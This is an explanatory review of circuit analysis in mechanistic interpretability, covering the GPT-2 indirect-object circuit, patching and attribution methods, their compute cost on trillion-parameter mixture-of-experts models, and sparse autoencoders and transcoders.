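# Circuit analysis of trillion-parameter language models: its cost, its measures and its link with capabilities research

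## What is a circuit, and why does the size of the model matter?

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher picks one behaviour of a language model, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the circuit, the small set of internal parts that produces it. Researchers have done this in detail for models with around a hundred million parameters, the numerical weights set during training. The largest models now open to download have more than twenty thousand times as many parameters.

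Given the words "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does it. OpenAI released that model in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards, with about 124 million parameters. Over 100,000 such sentences, it rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the example, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model, presumably because its measure requires the model to rate the right name above every other word, not just above the other name.

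### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" as their measure.

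Attention heads move information from one token to another. At a given token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that token and each earlier one. The better the match, the more strongly the head "attends" to that position, and the more it copies from there (what it copies is the value). GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 in all. Heads in the same layer work side by side and their outputs simply add up. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th head in that layer, the stream comes out as

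$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

The sum is convenient for anyone studying the model, because it lets them take out one head's contribution and leave the rest in place.

Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and turns it into a single number, its activation. The MLP then adds a weighted mix of those activations to the stream.

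### Circuits, and how to test one

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons. An edge carries one component's output to another, for instance from an early head to the queries of a later one. A circuit is a subset of this graph that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour.

That is a causal claim, and researchers test it by interfering with the model. The crudest method is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative and seeing what the model can no longer do. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced activations with zero, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant, so they used averages instead. They averaged each head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated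 and no answer was right. This average keeps the information about grammar but removes the information about which person is which. To run a circuit on its own, they ablated every head outside it in this way and measured the logits.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the Mary-and-John sentence and its three-name counterpart, and copies one activation from the three-name run into the other. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks sharply, that component carried something the answer depended on. Wang and colleagues added a variant called path patching, in which the copied activation reaches only a chosen destination, so that it measures the effect of an edge rather than a whole component.

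### How GPT-2 small gets to "Mary"

The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, or 18% of the model's heads. The paper also gives a figure of 1.1%, which counts each head separately at each token position. Together the heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow: collect the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the heads that act directly on the logits and found three *name mover* heads in the later layers. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

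Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four *S-inhibition* heads (S for subject), which explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". These heads attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output lowers the name movers' attention to "John". This output carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position where that name first appeared, and the position matters more.

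The S-inhibition heads get the position from two groups of earlier heads. *Duplicate token* heads attend from the second "John" to the first and register the repetition. *Induction* heads rely on a *previous token* head, which records at the word after the first "John" ("went", in this sentence) that "John" came just before it. The induction head at the second "John" matches that record. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from these two groups with the position information altered, performance fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the heads pass along something like a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name itself.

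The remaining groups of heads fit together less neatly. Two *negative name mover* heads push against the right answer. The team speculates that this hedging spares the model heavy penalties when it is wrong. When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to break, but the logit gap shrank by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled eight of these *backup name movers*, and suggested that the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched parts off. Whatever its cause, the redundancy is a problem for the method, because ablating an important component can make it look dispensable.

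The account also leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The study did not establish what they contribute. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on several criteria, and it failed the hardest test.

### Features and superposition

An analyst needs units smaller than whole layers to study the inside of an MLP. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

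A network with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each one an arrow of length one in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Any two arrows have a dot product of $\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, so activating one concept disturbs the readings for the other two. This rarely does harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Each concept now corresponds to a direction in the plane rather than to a single neuron, and researchers call such a direction a feature.

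Researchers cannot read features directly from a model's weights, so they train additional networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) to find them, which takes considerable compute. Researchers disagree about whether superposition makes the model's own neurons as useless for analysis as this approach implies.

### What a trillion parameters means in 2026

Most models of this size with published designs are mixtures of experts (MoE). An MoE layer has many parallel MLPs, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

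A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. *Kimi K2 Base*, the model card for an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion and 104 billion for its successor, so each token uses less than 4% of the model's parameters. Other companies have also announced open-weight models with at least a trillion parameters. Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, reports 55 billion active parameters for Ergo, which Amazon announced on 1 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, covers a model from a European company.

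Developers of the leading closed models do not usually disclose how large the models are. A comparison table in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, gives total and active parameters for the open models and dashes for the three closed ones. Calling a closed model "trillion-parameter" is therefore a guess, though often a reasonable one. Outsiders could not look for circuits in a closed model anyway, because that requires access to its activations.

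| | GPT-2 small | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 124 million | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active per token | 124 million | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 61 | 93 |
| Attention heads (layers × heads per layer) | 144 | 3,904 | 8,928 |
| Experts per MoE layer | none | 384, plus 1 shared | 896, plus 2 shared |
| Experts chosen per token | none | 8 | 16 |
| MLP neurons (approximate) | 37 thousand | 47 million | 254 million |

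*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation needed to run a model depends on its active parameters, but the memory depends on its total parameters, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. A single run of K3 therefore takes far less computation than its total of 2.8 trillion parameters suggests. But at four bits per parameter, the full model still fills about 1.4 terabytes of memory before any analysis begins.

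Where the parameters are also matters for circuit analysis. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 efficiently, describes the model's MoE layers. The router computes 896 scores from the residual stream, one for each expert, adds a correction to each and keeps the top sixteen. Each expert is an MLP with 3,072 neurons and three weight matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. The 896 experts in each of the 92 MoE layers therefore hold 2.7 trillion parameters in total, roughly 97% of the model. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs hold a little under half of the parameters. Most of the growth between the two models has therefore been in MLPs, which the indirect-object circuit leaves out.

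Larger models also have more attention heads, and the number of possible connections between heads grows faster than the number of heads. If each pair of heads in different layers counts as one possible edge, GPT-2 small has 9,504 edges and K3 has about 39 million. Routing adds a difficulty that GPT-2 small does not have. There are around $7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose 16 experts from 896, and two tokens in the same sentence may pass through quite different experts. Patching an early component can also change the routing in a later layer. When it does, part of the measured effect comes from experts that were not active in the original run.

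The standard picture of a transformer fits K3 only loosely. In GPT-2, attention heads move information along the text, and the residual stream carries it through the depth of the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes two changes to how information flows in these directions, so the old tools may not carry over unchanged. Differences appeared even at a much smaller scale. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had studied, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

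### Three questions, and two meanings of "tradeoff"

What does circuit analysis cost on a model this size, and why? Is there an agreed measure that others can use to check whether a proposed circuit is right? Can research that makes models understandable be kept separate from research that makes them more capable?

The question about capability needs some care, because people use the phrase "interpretability-capability tradeoff" for two separate claims.

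Legibility cost is what a developer gives up by building a model that is easier to interpret. Suppose someone trained a small model under a constraint that gave each job to a single attention head, with no backup heads and no heads counteracting it, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly worse than an unconstrained model trained with the same compute. The legibility cost would be the loss in performance, or the extra compute needed to make it up. Researchers can measure this, at least at small scale, by training both models and comparing them.

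The other claim is about capability spillover, a gain in what AI systems can do that results from interpretability research, intended or not. The indirect-object study shows how spillover might begin. Knowing that the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names repeat. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such passages without knowing the circuit. Still, a developer who learns of such a weakness can train it away, which makes the model more capable. Evidence for spillover has to come from the history of the field, by tracing what developers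 took from interpretability papers, what they built with it, and whether they would have built it without those papers.

Neither claim implies the other. Readable models might perform as well as other models while the research behind them speeds up AI development a great deal, or the reverse might be true. A large loss of performance would give a company a reason not to build readable models, whereas a large speedup in AI development would give a safety researcher a reason to hesitate before publishing.

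## What does it cost to search a large model for a circuit?

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand. Since 2023, researchers have automated much of the patching. On the largest models, the compute needed would differ between methods by a factor of millions. Researchers usually measure this compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one prompt.

### How many edges are there?

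The compute needed to search a model for a circuit depends on what counts as a part of the model. In the most common scheme, each attention head and each MLP is a node, and a head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. The residual stream connects every node to every later input, so each of these connections is an edge.

Take a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. Before layer $\ell$, counting from zero, there are $\ell(H+1)$ heads and MLPs, plus the token embedding that starts the stream. The layer has $3H+1$ inputs, and each of them reads from all of these. Its MLP also reads from the $H$ heads in the same layer, and the final output reads from everything. Summing over the layers gives

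$$E = (3H+1)\left[L + \frac{(H+1)L(L-1)}{2}\right] + LH + L(H+1) + 1.$$

By this count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which is also the number that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports. This is larger than the 9,504 pairs of heads because it includes the MLPs and counts each head's three inputs separately. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers of 25 heads, has 2,235,025 edges, and *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but 69 times as many edges.

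If Kimi K2, with its 61 layers of 64 heads, were wired like GPT-2, and each MoE layer counted as a single node, it would have about 23 million edges. Kimi K3 would have about 120 million.

Exact patching needs a forward pass for each thing it tests, so a rough calculation can turn such numbers into running times. Suppose a server with eight GPUs runs K2 at 14,000 tokens a second, and the prompt is 100 tokens long. The times below are an illustration, not a measurement.

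| What to patch in Kimi K2 | Number | Time for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP or MoE layers | 3,965 | 28 seconds |
| Edges between them | 23 million | 46 hours |
| Active neurons, at each token separately | 110 million | 9 days |
| Edges, with each expert as its own node | 460 million | 38 days |

Patching an edge changes nothing before the node it leads into, so a careful programmer could skip recomputing the earlier layers and cut the 46 hours to about a third. But one prompt is rarely enough. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for the indirect-object task, and an edge search over that many would take the server five years without this shortcut.

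So the choice of unit matters far more than the size of the model. On these assumptions, patching every head and layer of a trillion-parameter model takes less than half a minute. Neurons are far more numerous, even in older models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. By that count K2, which has fourteen times as many parameters, would have only about 1.1 billion active neuron nodes, because only nine of the 385 experts in an MoE layer run on any given token.

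### Testing edges one at a time

Exact patching was already hard to run on GPT-2 small. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared it with other methods only on a tiny four-layer model, because it took too much computation on GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small the following year, but described it as slow.

It also tests each edge with the rest of the model intact, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. For example, when a name mover head is ablated, a backup name mover head compensates for the loss. More computing power would not fix this defect.

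*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) proposed a greedy search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which avoids part of this problem.

ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each node, it removes incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with the value from a contrasting prompt. After each removal, it compares the output probabilities with the full model's using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves the edge out and runs the next test on the remaining edges.

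Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

As published, ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes it needs is proportional to the number of edges. That number grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially, as Syed and colleagues write. The more serious problem for a large model is that ACDC must run its tests in order, since each one depends on which edges have already been removed. Exact patching of K2 could spread its 23 million runs over a thousand servers. ACDC could use the extra servers to run more prompts at each step, but at a tenth of a second per step it would still need almost 27 days.

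The order in which ACDC visits heads also affects which circuit it finds. Suppose two heads do the same job and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first one it visits, because the other still does the job, and then has to keep the second. Reversing the order would give a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

They also report that ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. In the indirect-object task, it recovered these only at very small thresholds. Results also depended heavily on the patching method. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with activations from contrasting prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when the team patched in zeros. A researcher who does not already know the circuit has no obvious way to tell which method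 to trust.

### Estimating every edge with one gradient

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the millions of forward passes with calculus. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let $f(a)$ be the score of interest, such as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John", as a function of that one activation. Exact patching measures $f(a') - f(a)$, which requires running the model with $a'$ in place. But if $f$ is close to a straight line between the two values, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

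$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla f(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes this gradient for every component in a single backward pass. So the method needs a forward pass on each prompt, to get all the values of $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass.

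Syed and colleagues applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v f,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. Each node needs only one difference and each input only one gradient, and the 23 million edge scores are then dot products between them. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of the score and keeps the top $k$.

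A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many edges there are. Under the assumptions above, the time for K2 falls from 46 hours to about 0.03 seconds. This comparison is somewhat unfair to exact patching, because a backward pass also has to keep intermediate values in memory, and serving software for a model of this size does not usually compute gradients. Still, the saving is so large that almost every later method builds on this one.

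### Where the estimate goes wrong

Models contain many highly nonlinear functions. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching gives a tiny score to a component that matters a lot.

One source of error in the linear estimate is saturation. When only one key changes, the attention a head pays to that token is a sigmoid function of the match between query and key, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the match score is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the other. The head's attention to the token is then 0.998 on the first and 0.002 on the second, so patching the key removes almost all of that attention. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is $-12 \times 0.0025$, or about −0.03, when the true change is −0.995. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than thirty for a head that attends very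 firmly to one token, which is the kind of head a circuit analyst wants to find.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation, where a component raises the score directly but lowers it by a similar amount through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look far smaller than it is. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. For K2 that would mean 61 backward passes, far fewer than the 23 million forward passes.

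They call the combination AtP\* and recommend it as a filter. After ranking the nodes, the researcher patches the top ones exactly, which removes any whose effect was overestimated. Missed nodes are harder to find, so the researcher also patches random subsets of the remaining nodes together and uses the results to put a statistical bound on the largest effect among them. They tested these methods on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They mention Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neurons only to explain why a faster method is needed.

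Hanna and colleagues took a different route to the same problem. In their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the gradient comes from several points between the two prompts instead of only one. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v f\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

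In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at five evenly spaced points from −6 to 6 gives an estimated change of −0.98, which is almost exactly right. The example makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, and values deeper in the model may not move in a straight line between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$, which takes about as much compute as sixteen forward passes.

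Averaging also removes a failure that affects plain EAP whenever the score is the KL divergence from the original model. That divergence is never negative and is zero on the unpatched run, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Plain EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation and found poor agreement, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. EAP also tended to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. Yet it matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. One possible explanation is that a researcher only needs the important edges to rank near the top, so large errors further down do no harm. Another is that the hand-found circuits are themselves unreliable, which Syed and colleagues accept as a limitation. They got even better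 results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

Hanna and colleagues patched everything outside each circuit and measured how much of GPT-2 small's behaviour survived, which avoided relying on hand-found circuits. A score of 1 matches the full model's performance. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP too low. But on the indirect-object task, measured by the logit gap, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

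This last result is a reason to worry about using gradients on a trillion-parameter model. The indirect-object task is the best-studied one in the field, and the model was small enough to check with exact patching. On K2, a researcher might have enough compute to check the top few thousand edges, but not all 23 million.

### Learning the circuit

Bian and colleagues train a set of dials, one for each edge, all at the same time. If $h_j$ is the output of node $j$, its contribution to a later node becomes

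$$\lambda_{ji} h_j + (1 - \lambda_{ji})\,\epsilon_j,$$

where $\lambda_{ji}$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the node's normal output. Training rewards the dials for preserving the model's output and penalises them for letting information through. The edges that still carry a clean signal at the end make up the circuit. Because the edges train together, the method can in principle notice combinations that one-at-a-time tests miss, and it needs no contrasting prompts during training.

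On GPT-2 XL, Bian and colleagues compared circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges, or about 1.3% to 3.1% of the total. On the indirect-object task, their circuits preserved a larger logit gap than EAP's. When they searched for heads in GPT-2 small, ACDC did better than their method on the greater-than task. Training their method takes many forward and backward passes, and each pass takes more compute than usual because each input needs its own mixture of all the earlier outputs, instead of the single running sum that every head in a layer reads in an ordinary run.

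The most recent of these methods, CircuitLasso, uses no interventions (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*). It records activations at various places in the model over many prompts, then uses linear regression to predict the activations at each place from those at all earlier places. The regression penalizes the size of the coefficients (the "lasso"), which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero coefficients give the circuit's edges.

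With $L$ recording places of width $d$ and $M$ prompts, the regression for place $\ell$ has $(\ell-1)d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, so one step of the solver costs about $M(\ell-1)d^2$ operations. Adding up over all places gives $ML(L-1)d^2/2$. The solver needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the best solution, and so the total cost is

$$O\!\left(\frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}}\right).$$

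The length of the prompt does not appear, because CircuitLasso averages the activations over all the tokens before it begins. EAP-IG has to process every token, so CircuitLasso wins when prompts are long. If prompts are still short compared with the model's width, Yin and colleagues prove that their method is cheaper when the number of tokens exceeds

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

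where $S$ is the number of layers and $f$ is the ratio of the MLP's width to the model's, typically 4. With two recording places per layer and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the threshold is about 32 tokens for 12 layers and 168 tokens for 61. The constants in such formulas are only rough, but the trend is worth noticing: the advantage shrinks as models get deeper, because the regression cost grows with the square of the number of places. Yin and colleagues are also too generous to their rival. They charge EAP-IG for one gradient calculation, where Hanna and colleagues use five, and correcting this lowers the thresholds to roughly a fifth.

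The CircuitLasso experiments used small transformers with known circuits, plus the indirect-object task. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per case on average, against 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. Accuracy was similar, with an average of 3.2 wrong or missing edges for CircuitLasso, 3.0 for EAP-IG and 3.6 for EAP. These averages are less impressive given that the sixteen synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges each, and in one with eight edges both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made eleven errors. The threefold saving in time over EAP-IG is also modest, since EAP-IG already needs only a few passes per prompt.

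CircuitLasso's edges also support a weaker claim than the other methods' edges. A nonzero coefficient shows that two activations vary together across prompts, but the method doesn't intervene to test whether one affects the other. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a link between a feature for "hunger" and a later one for words ending in "-self", which they attribute to the two appearing in the same sentences. Averaging over tokens also discards position, and the indirect-object circuit works largely by passing along a token's position. The method seems best suited to narrowing down candidates for patching.

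Yin and colleagues designed the method for features. The dictionary they used for GPT-2 small has 32,768 features per layer, compared with 768 numbers in the residual stream, so the regression between two layers takes about 1,800 times as much computation with features. They also ran the method on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, where it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a patching-based method. That run only selected features at a single layer, so it did not trace a circuit through the model.

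### The hardest version of the problem

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that works. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subsets, and every practical method searches only a tiny fraction of them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could do better. They studied many versions of the problem in plain MLPs, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own, and found that many are intractable. If a problem is NP-hard, for example, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, assuming P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. Many of the problems remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

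Some weaker questions are easy, such as finding a working circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable. Suppose neurons are removed one at a time, in any order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some step removing a single neuron breaks a working circuit. The circuit just before that step is the one required, and a binary search can find it. Even for the 254 million MLP neurons in K3, 28 tests are enough. However, many of the other neurons in that circuit may contribute nothing.

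The hardness results concern the worst case, though, and such proofs typically build networks whose weights encode difficult logic puzzles. Networks trained on text may be much easier to search. ACDC found a 68-edge circuit for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which suggests that at least some of the model's behaviours have compact circuits that a greedy search can find. The results do rule out a fast, general method that is certain to return the smallest circuit, so a researcher who claims to have found the smallest circuit needs evidence from the particular model.

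### How large a model has anyone searched?

The best-known attempt on a large model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions. It examined only how the model gets from knowing the right answer to giving the right letter. The standard tools, activation patching and related methods, also worked on a model of this size. They identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that act on the output, including some "correct letter" heads that favour the letter of the right answer.

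Those heads were important parts of a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the team could say only roughly what they computed. On ordinary questions, the team could compress the heads' queries and keys a great deal without losing performance, and what remained seemed partly to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, however, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

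Automated searches since then have mostly used smaller models. The largest one Yin and colleagues cite is CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which was searched in 2024 using trained gates much like the dials described above. By the formula given earlier, it has about 3.9 million edges, a sixth as many as K2. In *Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from February, Minneker (2026) states that nobody has reverse-engineered a complete circuit in a model of 70 billion parameters or more. Minneker gives no source for this, but the studies described here do not contradict it.

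The computation needed for forward passes cannot be the whole reason. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as Chinchilla, so each pass should take less computation than those Lieberum and colleagues ran in 2023. Memory is a bigger obstacle, and few academic groups have the hardware to load the whole model. However, even though patching worked in Chinchilla, the explanation fell short, and the algorithms developed since then only reduce the computation that patching needs.

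## What does it cost to translate a large model into readable features?

Components like those found in Chinchilla are hard to explain partly because a whole MLP does many unrelated jobs. Many researchers therefore look for circuits among features instead, and they train a second network to find those features. For a trillion-parameter model, this second network could easily be larger than the model itself.

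### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one layer for one token, and tries to rebuild it by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. In the simplest version, training minimises

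$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

with the directions held at a fixed length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that most features are at zero on any given token. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than $x$ has numbers could copy $x$ exactly and tell a researcher nothing new. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse, so an SAE's error means little without its L0, the average number of active features per token.

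This objective does not reward features for being understandable. Researchers check whether a feature is understandable afterwards, by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common.

A sparse feature circuit uses SAE features as its nodes and attribution patching to estimate its edges. But a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the edge depends on what else is active.

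### Transcoders, and the cross-layer kind

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A feature in one transcoder then affects a feature in a later one only through the residual stream and attention heads. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, that path involves only addition and matrix multiplication, so the influence is linear and easy to compute.

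Predicting an MLP's output from its input is harder than reconstructing a vector. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that at equal sparsity, transcoders damaged the 2-billion-parameter model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. The paper's list of possible reasons includes a bug in the code and that transcoders work less well on larger or more modern models.

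Graphs built from ordinary transcoders also contain a lot of repetition. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an 18-layer research model at Anthropic produced a chain of seven features in successive layers that all stood for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is then

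$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

With a CLT, the Copenhagen chain collapsed into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But with one transcoder per layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in turn, and the CLT's graph shows none of this. If the model itself works that way, the CLT produces the right output through different steps from the model's.

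### How to build and prune an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one output token on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLPs with the CLT's features. The replacement isn't exact, so at every layer and token they add an error node, a fixed vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the real one on this prompt, and its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

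The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, the $W_{\text{dec}}$ terms are the vectors it writes at each layer, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ links where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Apart from constant terms, the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

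The program runs one backward pass per active feature. Anthropic's largest CLT had about 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt would need around 23,500 passes. These would take about six minutes on a server that runs Kimi K2 at 14,000 tokens a second, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. The backward passes should be faster than that because they skip the MLPs. Exact edge patching would take 46 hours.

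Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

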